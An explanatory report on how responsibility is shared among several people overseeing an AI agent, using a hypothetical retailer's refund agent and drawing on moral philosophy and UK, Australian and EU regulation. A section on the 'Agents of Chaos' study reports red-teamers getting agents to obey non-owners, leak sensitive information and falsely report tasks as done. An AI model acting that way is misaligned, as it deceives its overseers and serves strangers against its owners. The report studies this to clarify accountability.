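Searches of the research literature found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that measured how well two or more people oversaw the same AI agent. Theoretical work also leaves much of the question open. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines human oversight as needing "one or more people" to monitor a system and intervene, which allows for shared oversight. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) deliberately covers only one person supervising agents. Its framework could technically accommodate several supervisors, but its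 account of who is responsible does not easily extend to them.

A few experiments have studied related situations. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs of people discussed a decision with an AI agent and reported how much of the effort they had left to it. Participants with stronger preferences reported less loafing when the interface placed the agent in the discussion as an equal than when it kept the agent at the edge or in a separate room. The other participants reported no difference. The study concerns people leaving work to an agent, and it relies on self-reports, which did not reveal loafing in the chemical plant experiment.

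*Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025) found that co-writers who shared AI agents in one document treated the agents and their output as common property, but saw each agent's profile, which describes its role, as belonging to its creator. If sponsors behave the same way, Tom may read the refund agent's payments every week without questioning the instructions that Maya wrote. Maya would then be the only person checking the most important settings, even though she and Tom share the duty to check.

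How responsible an overseer feels can depend on the choices available as well as the number of people involved. In *Don't blame me* (2026), one person had to resolve a dangerous situation while an AI system blocked the actions it classed as unsafe. People felt less responsible when only one action remained available. An approval screen that makes refusal difficult could therefore weaken even a sole reviewer's sense of responsibility.

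Evidence from software development covers agents in real use, but it is not experimental. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, in projects that received them from both agents and people. About 71% of the agents' proposals had a recorded review. Of those, 57.6% were reviewed only by other agents, 34.3% by both people and agents, and 8.1% only by people. So only about 30% of all the agents' proposals had a recorded review by a person, though people may have looked at others without leaving a comment.

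A company that counts such reviews as second checks may have far fewer human checkers than it thinks. The names in the record may not show who checked a change, either. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology startup where coding agents worked through employees' own accounts. When agents work this way, an approval under an employee's name is weaker evidence that the employee read the change. If Luis let an agent use his account, the retailer's two-approval rule could accept Priya's change after only one person had looked at it.

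Human reviewers also have to keep up with the agents. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that when agents produce decisions faster than people can understand them, approval becomes a formality. Adding a second approver to each decision makes this worse if the same group of people has to supply both approvals.

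One way to save the second person's time is to call on them only when there is a disagreement. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) studies a method in which a person and an AI system judge a case separately, and a tiebreaker decides if they differ. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first person and the tiebreaker are each right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and all three judge independently. They reach the right answer in 82.6% of cases, and the tiebreaker reviews only 38% of them. When people and the AI are only moderately accurate, however, a person with even a modest ability to recognise bad advice can do better by seeing the AI's answer first. For refunds, the retailer could hide the agent's proposed decision from the approver and send disagreements to Tom.

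The automation experiments are the most directly relevant of the older evidence because the participants did roughly what a sponsor does. They watched a system that was nearly always right while other work competed for their attention. But their sessions lasted under an hour, and they could find the answers in the raw readings. Judging whether a £1,900 refund is a mistake takes more knowledge, and a second person may have some that the first lacks.

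The hospital and code-review studies apply to approvals of payments and changes, where one person examines another's work. The volunteer's dilemma applies to alarms that several people receive without seeing one another's responses. Bystander research is only an analogy because its subjects usually have no assigned duty to the person in trouble, whereas Maya and Tom have accepted a role, know each other and will face questions on Monday.

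The retailer could test whether its own reviewers loaf when they share the job. Airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans to keep screeners alert. Luis could similarly add fake incorrect refunds to the approval queue and block the agent from paying them. Some pairs of reviewers would see only their joint score, while reviewers in the other pairs would each see their own. If loafing lowers a pair's catch rate from 91% to 77%, as in the example above, about 100 fake refunds per group would usually be enough to detect it.

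## When many people shaped a failure, who is responsible for it?

On Monday morning the managing director asks who is responsible for the wrong refunds. Priya points out that three people approved the higher limit. Tom replies that the change would have gone through without him, because it needed only two approvals. Luis did not know that the agent made mistakes, and Maya assumed that finance had checked the risk. All of this could be true, but if the managing director accepts every excuse, nobody is responsible for a loss of up to £800,000.

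So many government officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the whole group. Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and he would rather examine what each person did and whether they had a real choice.

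The retailer could blame only "the refund team" as a whole. In a later essay, *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) accepts that it can make sense to fine or condemn an organisation. But if nobody looks at what each person did, someone who did great harm is treated the same as someone who did almost none. Individual members also end up bearing the penalty and making the repairs.

### Why software involves so many hands

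The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. According to the summary of her essay in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), responsibility can become hard to locate at four levels. A company may have nobody responsible for all the decisions about a product. Separate groups of engineers write its parts, those parts depend on other software, and the hardware may also be at fault. The people who acted last before a failure are often not the ones who made the important decisions.

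Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning increases the number of people who can contribute to a failure. One group defines the task and chooses the data, another selects and trains a model, and a third monitors it in use. A bias in the data can grow when developers later choose between versions of the model. Many companies also start from a general-purpose model that many people at another firm helped build. If that firm never specified what the model was suitable for, it may share the blame for a bad use. Cooper and colleagues still think tracing such harms is possible, though technically difficult.

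With an agent, the people who grant it tools and permissions are also involved. Suppose the refund agent started making mistakes because its supplier had updated the underlying model on Friday. The managing director could question Maya, Tom, Priya and Luis without speaking to anyone who had decided on the update.

### Nobody to blame, several people to blame, or no way to tell

After a failure like this, people often say "nobody is responsible" when they mean only that they cannot find the person who is. It helps to separate three situations.

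Sometimes nobody is to blame. The bank might have changed a code without warning, so the agent read successful refunds as failed ones and paid them again. If no reasonable check would have caught this, the retailer still has to deal with the loss, but it has no grounds to punish anyone.

Sometimes several people are each fully to blame. If Priya skipped her tests, and Luis knew this and approved the change anyway, both chose freely and knew the relevant facts, so neither person's fault excuses the other's.

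In other cases, someone is to blame but can't be identified. For example, someone might have rewritten the agent's instructions from an administrator account that five people share. If the retailer concludes that this was nobody's fault, it will probably keep the shared account, and the same thing can happen again.

Some philosophers go further and argue that a group can be responsible for an outcome even when none of its members is. Philip Pettit made this argument in 2007, and others have called such cases the problem of "no hands". In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) think that philosophers reach such conclusions too quickly, mainly because of their methods.

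Pettit's example was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Ferries had sailed with open doors before, but communication within the company was so poor that prosecutors could not prove that the employees they had charged with manslaughter knew about this. The company's failings therefore helped the defendants, and the case collapsed.

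One response is to look for an earlier choice that led to the failure. A doctor who harms a patient without knowing a drug's danger may have chosen to skip a compulsory training session on it. Somebody at the ferry company may have had the job of making sure that reports of open doors reached managers, and may have neglected it. At the retailer, Tom might have had no warning of the wrong refunds on Saturday because he had switched off the payment alerts in March. He would then be answerable for switching them off.

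Thompson thinks the harm from an organisational disaster can exceed the combined blame for every individual fault, even when an investigator has found them all. A minor lapse, such as Tom muting an alert, can contribute to an enormous loss, but it would be unfair to blame him as though he had intended it.

### Testing the excuses

Thompson would hold a person responsible if their act or omission was a cause of the outcome and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Each part of that test rules out some of Monday's excuses.

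Tom's excuse is that the other two approvals were enough, but Maya and Luis can say the same. If the excuse works for all three, none of them is responsible for approving the change. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had other acts not already been sufficient. Tom's approval counts because it would have been necessary if Maya had been the only other person to approve.

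Luis says he did not know the agent made mistakes. Ignorance is a good excuse unless he chose not to find out or was careless. Thompson requires only that a senior official knew mistakes of that kind were likely, not that he foresaw the exact one. A security reviewer should expect an automated payment system to pay some wrong refunds, even if he cannot predict which ones.

Priya might say that she had no choice because the managing director had demanded a higher limit by Friday. Officials who say this usually mean that they disliked all their options. Thompson asks which options they had. Priya could have proposed £500 instead of £2,000, or kept a cap on the agent's total daily payments. If she suggested both and the managing director refused, he also needs to explain his decision.

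Thompson also advises investigators to be precise about the outcome. Raising the limit may have played no part in the agent paying 400 refunds in error, but it raised the possible cost of those refunds by £720,000. Priya and the approvers must answer for that increase, though someone else, or nobody, may have to answer for the errors.

### Does sharing responsibility leave less for each person?

People often treat responsibility as a pie, so that someone who shares it with three others gets only a slice instead of the whole. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman objected to this view in 1985, and some philosophers now call it the "pie fallacy".

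Their argument compares two cases. In the first, a gunman shoots a man dead. In the second, he does the same, but another gunman fires at the same moment, and either bullet would have been enough to kill. The first gunman is equally responsible in both cases, because he acts with the same intention and knowledge and his bullet is just as deadly. Responsibility therefore cannot be a fixed quantity, because adding a second shooter would then make the first less responsible.

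On this view, how responsible someone is depends only on their own connection to the outcome, so two people can each be fully responsible. The managing director cannot reduce Priya's responsibility merely by adding approvers.

The argument is more complicated if the victim is so tough that it takes two bullets to kill him. Zimmerman thought this made no difference, because whether any shot kills depends on other conditions, such as the victim not wearing a bulletproof vest. But other critics of the pie picture treat the missing vest as background and the second bullet as a cause, so each shot only contributes to the death and each gunman is somewhat less responsible. Even on their view, the first gunman's responsibility would be reduced by the same amount if the second gun had fallen off a shelf and gone off by accident, so the reduction doesn't come from another person's guilt.

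They apply the same reasoning to people who act later. Suppose someone plants a bomb and lights the fuse, the fuse goes out, and a passing enemy of the victim relights it. The bomber seems less responsible than if the bomb had gone off as planned. But the same is true if lightning relights the fuse, so the bomber's responsibility has not moved to the enemy. Responsibility depends on how far the original act was enough to cause the harm in normal circumstances. It is normal for approval to follow a proposal, so Priya cannot claim that her colleagues' approvals interrupted the connection between her proposal and the loss.

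The best reply to this is that sharing can change each person's duties. If the three approvers agreed that Luis would look for fraud and Tom would look at the budget, Tom was entitled to leave fraud to Luis, so he is less to blame for missing a fraud than a sole approver would be. This seems right to me as a description of most workplaces, where nobody can check everything.

This does not support the view that responsibility is divided like a pie, though. Tom's duty was smaller because of an earlier agreement, and it would have been just as small if Luis had done his part perfectly. Where the approvers never agreed to divide the work, each still had a duty to do all of it.

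Compensation for a loss normally has to add up to the loss, so if one person pays more, another can pay less. This may be why it is so tempting to picture responsibility as a pie. How the law divides compensation is a separate question from how responsible each person was.

### How decisive was each approval?

Computer scientists have proposed a way to put a number on each person's part. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the ordinary test for a cause, which asks whether the outcome would have happened without it. That test fails when a candidate wins an election 11–0, because no single vote made a difference. They therefore count how many other things would have had to change before one person's act became decisive. If the smallest such number is k, the person's degree of responsibility is:

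1 / (k + 1)

Someone whose act was not a cause scores 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have had to switch sides before one vote could decide the result, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 election, every vote for the winner was decisive, so each of those voters scores 1.

For the refund agent, the outcome in question is that the higher limit took effect. Maya, Tom and Luis all approved it. Under the retailer's two-approval rule, Tom's answer would have been decisive only if one of the other two had refused, so k is 1 and Tom scores 1/2. Maya and Luis score the same. If all three had been required to approve, any one of them could have blocked the change, and each would score 1. Priya scores 1 under any rule, assuming nobody else would have proposed the change.

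| Approvals needed | Other approvers who would have had to refuse | Each approver's score | Priya's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Two | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Three | 0 | 1 | 1 |

More generally, if n people approve and the rule needs m approvals, each approver scores 1/(n − m + 1). With ten approvals where two are enough, each scores 1/9. A company could therefore give every approver a tiny score by inviting more of them, even if everyone reads the proposal as carefully as before.

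The scores do not have to add up to 1. They total 2.5 under the two-approval rule and 4 under unanimity. Even so, critics of the pie picture accuse Chockler and Halpern of repeating the fallacy, because an approver's score falls when more people approve. The two approaches can rank the same cases in opposite orders. If one approval is enough and three people approve, the critics would call each fully responsible, while the formula gives each a score of 1/3. If all three must approve, the critics would say that each only contributed, while the formula gives each a score of 1.

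Much of this conflict disappears if the formula measures something narrower than responsibility. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. A score of 1 means that a person could have prevented the outcome alone, which is useful for the managing director to know. Only Priya had that power under the two-approval rule, while all four people had it under unanimity.

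Even as a measure of causes, the formula leaves things out. A voter scores 1 whether the result was 1–0 or 100–99, although most people would feel less responsible in the larger vote. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses. Both get the same score, so Chockler and Halpern suggest giving contributions different weights in such cases.

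### From causing a loss to deserving blame

If Priya proposed the higher limit only because a customer complained about slow refunds, the complaint was decisive and the customer also scores 1. Nobody would blame the customer, who had no duty to protect the retailer's money and no reason to expect the loss.

Chockler and Halpern handle knowledge with a separate measure, the degree of blame. It takes every situation that a person thought possible before acting, and weights the person's score in each by how likely they thought it was:

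degree of blame = Σ (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. None of them knows which one, and all ten fire. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But if each thought he had a one-in-ten chance of holding the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

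Suppose Luis thought the higher limit had a 10% chance of leading to a serious loss, and expected Maya and Tom to approve it. His degree of blame is 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05. Now suppose Priya had attached a test report that Luis did not open, and any competent reader of it would have put the chance at 60%. If we judge Luis by what he should have known, his degree of blame is 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3. Priya wrote the report, so hers is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

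The retailer has to choose whose knowledge to use in the calculation, and from what time. After the weekend everyone knows that the higher limit was dangerous, and using that knowledge would make all the approvers look worse than they did when they approved it. Chockler and Halpern mention that different legal theories use what a person knew, what they should have known, or what they know afterwards. What Luis should have known beforehand seems the fairest standard for deciding whether he did his job badly.

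Expectations also affect which causes people notice. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of cause that accounts for what is normal. If the retailer's engineers always test a change and Priya did not, colleagues will probably name the missing test as the cause and overlook three routine approvals. That may be fair to Priya, but it can hide a routine that was bad from the start.

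Neither number is enough to assign moral blame. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives they had. Their formulas also don't include duties, so the retailer still has to ask what each person had agreed to check.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Investigators can also blame someone who had very little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the front of a car, which is built to collapse in a crash and protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the human operator nearest to it, whom Elish calls a moral crumple zone, may absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation.

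One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level and wrongly inferred from another reading that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Two days earlier, a worker had left other valves closed after a test, which nothing in the control room showed. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters. Journalists nevertheless blamed "human error" in early headlines, meaning error by the operators.

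The operators' actions made the accident much worse, and Elish does not claim they were blameless. She criticizes the coverage for concentrating on them and neglecting the people who had designed the control room, run the plant and regulated it.

A sponsor can easily end up in the same position. In Microsoft's directory, Maya can disable the refund agent but cannot change its settings. Even if the wrong refunds came from a supplier's update that she could neither see nor refuse, her name is first on the record and the managing director will call her first. She may owe him an explanation, but she does not deserve blame for the update.

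The higher limit is different because Maya approved it and could have objected. She would be a moral crumple zone for the errors but not for the extra money they cost. The retailer could avoid much of this unfairness by letting her refuse untested updates, or by stating that someone else is responsible for them.

Luis also risks being blamed because he was on call. If he took 20 minutes to stop the agent at 3 a.m., people may remember those minutes better than the week in which four colleagues put the new limit in place.

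One drawback of the idea is that anyone close to a failure can claim to be a crumple zone. Elish's definition requires that the person had limited control, so an investigator has to check how much control they had.

### The crash in Tempe

The March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, shows why checking matters. Elish wrote about the crash before anyone knew whether the safety driver would face charges, and prosecutors later charged only the driver.

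Uber had earlier put two people in each test car but then cut this to one. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the driver had failed to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers badly and done too little about the complacency that sets in when people watch a system that usually works. The board also listed as factors Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the fact that Herzberg was impaired and crossed outside a crosswalk.

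The driver fits Elish's description only in part. She could have watched the road but did not. However, other people had decided that she would do a monotonous job alone, with little supervision. Anyone who treats responsibility as a fixed total has to decide how much of it to shift from the driver to Uber. Without that assumption, both can be fully at fault, and the fact that only the driver was prosecuted tells us little about Uber's responsibility.

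A second person in the car might not have saved Herzberg, because the experiments on shared monitoring suggest that each person might have watched less closely. But a colleague in the next seat would almost certainly have noticed the phone.

### When an agent obeys someone other than its owner

In Tempe, everyone who contributed to the failure had an official connection to the car or the road. With an AI agent, a stranger can also contribute. *Agents of Chaos* reports a study from early 2026 in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents in a live laboratory, and some tried to make the agents fail. The agents had their own email accounts and long-term memory, and could run commands on a computer.

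Each agent had an owner, whom the study defines as the person who set it up and held administrative control. Anyone without that control was a non-owner. The researchers describe eleven failures. In some, agents followed instructions from non-owners or disclosed sensitive information. In several, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the system's state showed that it had not.

The study treats responsibility as belonging to people and institutions, but it does not settle who should answer for such harms and calls the questions about accountability and delegated authority unresolved. Part of the difficulty is that, under the study's definitions, an owner shapes an agent through instructions and permissions, while the company that supplies the model shapes it through training. So even when an agent has one named owner, at least two parties influenced what it did, and a non-owner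 who gave the instruction would be a third.

These were exploratory tests, in which one example is enough to show that a failure can happen, but not how often it would happen at a retailer. The agents also had unusually broad access, with unrestricted tools and the ability to edit their own operating instructions.

If a fraudster talked the refund agent into paying out £2,000, the fraudster would be responsible, but that would not excuse Luis, whose job includes protecting the agent from fraudsters, or Priya, if she had given the agent permissions it did not need. Their duties exist because some people will try to cheat the system.

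False reports of success make it harder to judge the sponsor. If the agent tells Maya it has cancelled a wrong payment, she might reasonably believe it the first time. Once she knows agents can report work they have not done, Thompson's standard for ignorance applies, and she needs to check the payment records or make sure somebody else does.

### Making someone answer for the arrangement itself

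At the retailer, much of the trouble came from the way people worked together. Three approvers relied on the same description, and it was no one's job to notice that. Thompson proposes making named people responsible for an organisation's design, with a duty to look for weaknesses like this and correct them or recommend a correction. If they failed to do so, everyone would know whom to blame, even if many people had contributed to the resulting disaster. He admits it is ironic that his solution involves even more people.

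Thompson wants these overseers to be independent and well informed, but recognises that these aims conflict, because the people who know most about an organisation tend to have friends and a career in it. Priya understands the refund agent best but should not judge the process that approved her own change. An internal auditor would be more independent, but would need Priya's help to understand what the agent can do.

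Thompson also thinks that a review of a past failure should name individual mistakes. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame, and one of its chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have broken up the commission. Thompson understands the political reasons for this choice but thinks it had serious drawbacks, because investigators need to separate personal errors from structural faults before they can correct either.

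For the retailer, that means asking both whether Luis should have opened the test report and why the approval system let him approve the change without opening it. If an auditor had already warned that approvers were skipping the reports, and the managing director had done nothing, he too would have to answer for the failure on Monday.

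## Do laws and official frameworks ask for one named person or several?

Courts and regulators apply their own rules, however the managing director chooses to divide the blame for the wrong refunds. Most AI law places duties on organisations. If the agent broke a contract with a customer, the customer would sue the retailer, whether the directory listed one sponsor or four. Some laws also apply to individuals, mainly in finance and in food and drug safety, and these laws are the clearest about how accountability is shared.

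### Senior managers in UK finance

The UK introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, when confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis. According to the government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the regime was meant to reduce harm to consumers and strengthen markets by upholding individual accountability. The government is reforming the regime, and in April it updated its response to a consultation on the changes.

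UK financial firms must get regulators' approval for the people in their most senior jobs and give each of them a written statement of their responsibilities. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety of banks and insurers.

Section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 sets out the "duty of responsibility". The FCA can act against someone under it if four conditions hold:

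1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The person was a senior manager of the firm at the time.
3. They were responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred.
4. They did not take the steps that one could reasonably expect of someone in their position to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

Section 66B gives the PRA a similar power. Under the fourth condition, the regulator has to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps, although people often call this condition a "reasonable steps" defence. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had done enough, but dropped the idea in 2016.

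The regulators normally expect one person to hold each responsibility, but two people may share one. The FCA's handbook gives three situations that can justify sharing: a job share, a handover from a departing manager to a successor, and a part of the business that two senior managers run together. In each case, both people answer for the whole responsibility. The FCA does not normally expect a firm to split a prescribed responsibility and give each person only part of it.

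Suppose a bank used an agent like the retailer's to pay compensation to customers, and Maya and Tom were senior managers who jointly ran that business. If the agent's payments broke a rule, the FCA could investigate both, and Maya could not defend herself by saying that Tom handled payments. But the FCA would have to judge separately the steps each of them took. If Tom had read the test report, objected to the new limit and warned the board, while Maya approved the limit without reading the report, the FCA might have a case only against Maya, and sharing the job with Tom would not reduce her exposure.

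Senior managers can delegate work, but a conduct rule requires them to choose a suitable person and oversee how that person does it. Another requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation. The PRA used that second rule against Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, after the bank moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018 and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 it fined him £81,620, after the two regulators had fined the bank £48.65 million. He had relied on a supplier's assurances about its readiness without adequately testing them. Someone who approves a change to an AI agent by relying on an engineer's summary makes much the same mistake.

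A firm cannot take over the financial risk either, because FCA rules forbid it from paying a penalty the FCA has imposed on an employee and forbid insurance against such penalties.

### What UK regulators said about AI in 2026

None of the regime's prescribed responsibilities covers AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists this among the main uncertainties for firms, which have to decide for themselves who is accountable. Several senior managers may therefore be responsible for the same agent, if one runs the business that uses it, another runs technology and a third runs operations.

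In a report that the law firm Linklaters (2026) dates to 20 January, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how the accountability rules apply to AI. A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI* says the request covered the level of assurance expected from senior managers when AI causes harm. Some in the industry had already objected that managers should not have to answer for systems they do not fully understand. HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that the FCA thought it reasonable to expect some understanding.

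On 6 July the FCA published the Mills Review, a study of how AI could change retail finance by 2030. Mondaq's *FCA's Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that the review found the existing framework a credible foundation. The review describes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, AI helps when someone asks. At the fourth, AI prepares the work and a person signs off the main steps. At the highest, AI carries out approved actions while a person monitors it. The refund agent is close to the highest level. A senior manager in charge of such an agent would struggle to show reasonable steps with a list of signatures, because nobody signs off most payments. Evidence that people monitored the agent and had a working way to stop it would matter more.

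The FCA published the guidance the committee had requested, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) gives the fullest account of it. The guidance gives examples of good and poor practice but creates no new regulatory expectations. The board should set the overall strategy and decide how much risk the firm will accept. The FCA considers it good practice for individual senior managers to be accountable for AI in their own business areas and to own its risks from the design stage. They need not be technical experts, but must understand enough to oversee and challenge what their staff do. Compliance, risk and audit teams should have the authority to intervene.

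Mondaq concludes that firms can arrange this in different ways, provided they can explain who oversees a system from day to day and who is ultimately accountable for it. Having Maya as sponsor and Luis on call is compatible with that. The FCA also warned firms not to rely too heavily on a person stepping in to prevent a bad outcome. If people keep having to correct an agent, the firm should consider changing the agent or how it is used, which is better than adding another approver.

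The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA found many firms still invest too little in governance, and some add it only after deploying a system. The regulator also plans a framework for agents in finance that covers their identity, the authority people delegate to them, what they execute and who is accountable.

David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the guidance does little to clarify what the regulator expects. His complaint has some force, because the hard question for a senior manager is how much checking counts as reasonable. Addleshaw Goddard notes that past enforcement decisions mostly predate modern AI, but it thinks the decisions about computer migrations already show that boards and senior managers must consider carefully what a new tool is for.

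The FCA published another page on 24 November, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) summarises the message as a reminder that obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. A bank therefore cannot treat the agent as the accountable party, and customers can still hold the bank to its duties when a senior manager also has a personal duty.

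### Australia's version

Australia's Financial Accountability Regime Act 2023 has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and large pension funds since March 2025. Companies must register their "accountable persons" with two regulators, one for financial safety and one for conduct. Each person must act honestly and with care, deal openly with the regulators, and take reasonable steps to prevent material breaches of certain laws and serious damage to the company's financial standing.

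Under the Australian act, several people can hold the same responsibility, in which case they are jointly accountable and the duties apply to each of them. As in the UK, one person may have taken reasonable steps when the other did not. The Australian act is more specific about these steps, which include suitable governance and risk controls, safeguards against inappropriate delegation, and procedures for finding and fixing problems. If Maya and Tom were joint accountable persons at an Australian bank, handing the refund limit to Priya without any safeguard would be a problem for both.

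The consequences for individuals also differ. Australian regulators can disqualify an accountable person, and the company must reduce the bonus of someone who fails in their duties. An accountable person can face a civil fine under the act for being knowingly involved in the company's breach, but not merely for failing to take reasonable steps.

One responsibility on Australia's list covers a product from its design to the compensation of customers when it goes wrong. This addresses the failures between departments that worried critics of a single AI risk owner, but it does so by making someone accountable for the whole process. A company can still make different people accountable for different products.

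### Competent people under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on providers, which develop AI systems or put their name on them, and deployers, which use them at work. For high-risk systems, Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk uses include choosing job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, but not issuing shop refunds.

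The article refers to "natural persons" in the plural, but it does not require two people for every system. Lawmakers wrote "at least two" where they wanted two. The article also does not require the deployer to publish names or choose a primary overseer. A deployer could give oversight to one well-trained employee or to a rota of ten, as long as each has real authority. Luis would not qualify if he had to watch the agent but could not stop it.

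Deployers that break Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. An employee does not become liable for that fine by agreeing to oversee the system. Adding a second overseer reduces the company's exposure only if it improves the oversight.

Article 14(5) is the act's only rule that requires two people to check the same result. It applies to remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people, often at a distance, by comparing them with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover unlocking a phone with a face, which only confirms that the user is who they claim to be.

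For example, if a stadium's cameras identified a visitor as someone banned for violence, a guard could not turn the visitor away on that basis until a second trained person had also confirmed the match. The act's introductory text allows the two to work for different organisations and one of them to be the system's operator. It also suggests that automatically recording their separate checks in the system's log may be enough. A log can show that two people confirmed the match, but hospital double-checks have shown that the second check can easily depend on the first.

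A large exception to the two-person rule covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. Authorities in these areas are among the most likely users of such systems, and their mistakes can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has delayed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The earlier date applies to uses the act lists, including remote biometric identification and hiring, and the later one to AI in certain products that already have their own EU safety rules.

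Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that dividing duties among companies will work well for agents. A model's supplier understands it best but cannot foresee every tool and permission a deployer will add. The deployer knows the setting but may not learn about the model's weaknesses in time. They use the term "many hands" for this split in knowledge and control, which leaves nobody with a full view of the risks. The act assumes companies can manage those risks using what their suppliers disclose. Gardhouse and colleagues argue deployers also need technical means to monitor and override the agent.

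Their hardest case is a company that makes a tool the agent uses, such as a payment connector. It may be neither a model provider nor a system provider under the act, in which case it has few direct duties. The act relies mainly on contracts to make such suppliers share information with the provider of a high-risk system. For the refund agent, the people named inside the retailer could all do their jobs and still miss a fault in the connector.

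A recent amendment deals with part of this. If a company changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, that company takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider must help with documents, known failures and access for testing. But the original provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly stating that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. Gardhouse and colleagues also suggest pooling information in the EU's AI Office, which would help regulators see patterns across companies but would not help the retailer work out which employee should have acted.

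### Two organisations, one full debt

Under Article 26 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations that jointly decide why and how to use personal data are joint controllers. They must agree openly who does what, including who answers people's requests for their data, and tell those people the essentials of the agreement. They may name one contact point, but a person can exercise their rights against any of the controllers, whatever the agreement contains.

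Maya and Tom are not joint controllers, because they make decisions on the retailer's behalf. The retailer and a payment company might be joint controllers if they built a shared database to detect refund fraud. The EU's Court of Justice has held that joint controllers need not be equally responsible, since they may be involved at different stages and to different degrees.

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, when several controllers are responsible for damage, the injured person can claim full compensation from any of them, even if their shares of responsibility are unequal. A controller is exempt only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the harm. A controller that pays in full can then recover the others' shares from them. Lawyers call this joint and several liability, and it exists in many other areas of law.

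Suppose the shared database wrongly labelled thousands of customers as fraudsters and caused £600,000 of damage, with the retailer 30% at fault and the payment company 70%. The customers could collect the full £600,000 from the retailer, which could then claim £420,000 from the payment company. If the payment company were bankrupt, the retailer might recover nothing. Under several liability, where each party owes only its own share, the retailer would pay £180,000, and the customers would lose the remaining £420,000 if the payment company couldn't pay.

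Under joint and several liability, if one wrongdoer is bankrupt, the other bears the loss instead of the victim. The victim still cannot collect twice. Adding a solvent partner can reduce what a company finally pays, but only after the company has dealt with the claim.

The same principle can apply to people inside a firm. In English law, an employee who negligently injures a stranger at work is personally liable, and the employer is normally vicariously liable for the same loss. The stranger can recover the full amount from either and usually sues the employer, which has more money and insurance. It is harder to claim compensation from an employee for lost money than for an injury, so a customer given the wrong refund would usually have no case against Maya personally, though the retailer could still discipline her.

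### Official roles that carry no liability of their own

Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI advises organisations to make people meaningfully accountable by allocating duties among decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users, and by setting out outside suppliers' duties in contracts. It does not call for one person to hold all the duties. A company that follows the framework has evidence of good practice, but the framework does not determine who must compensate a customer. Singapore discussed that question separately in a May 2026 paper on liability, which does not change the law.

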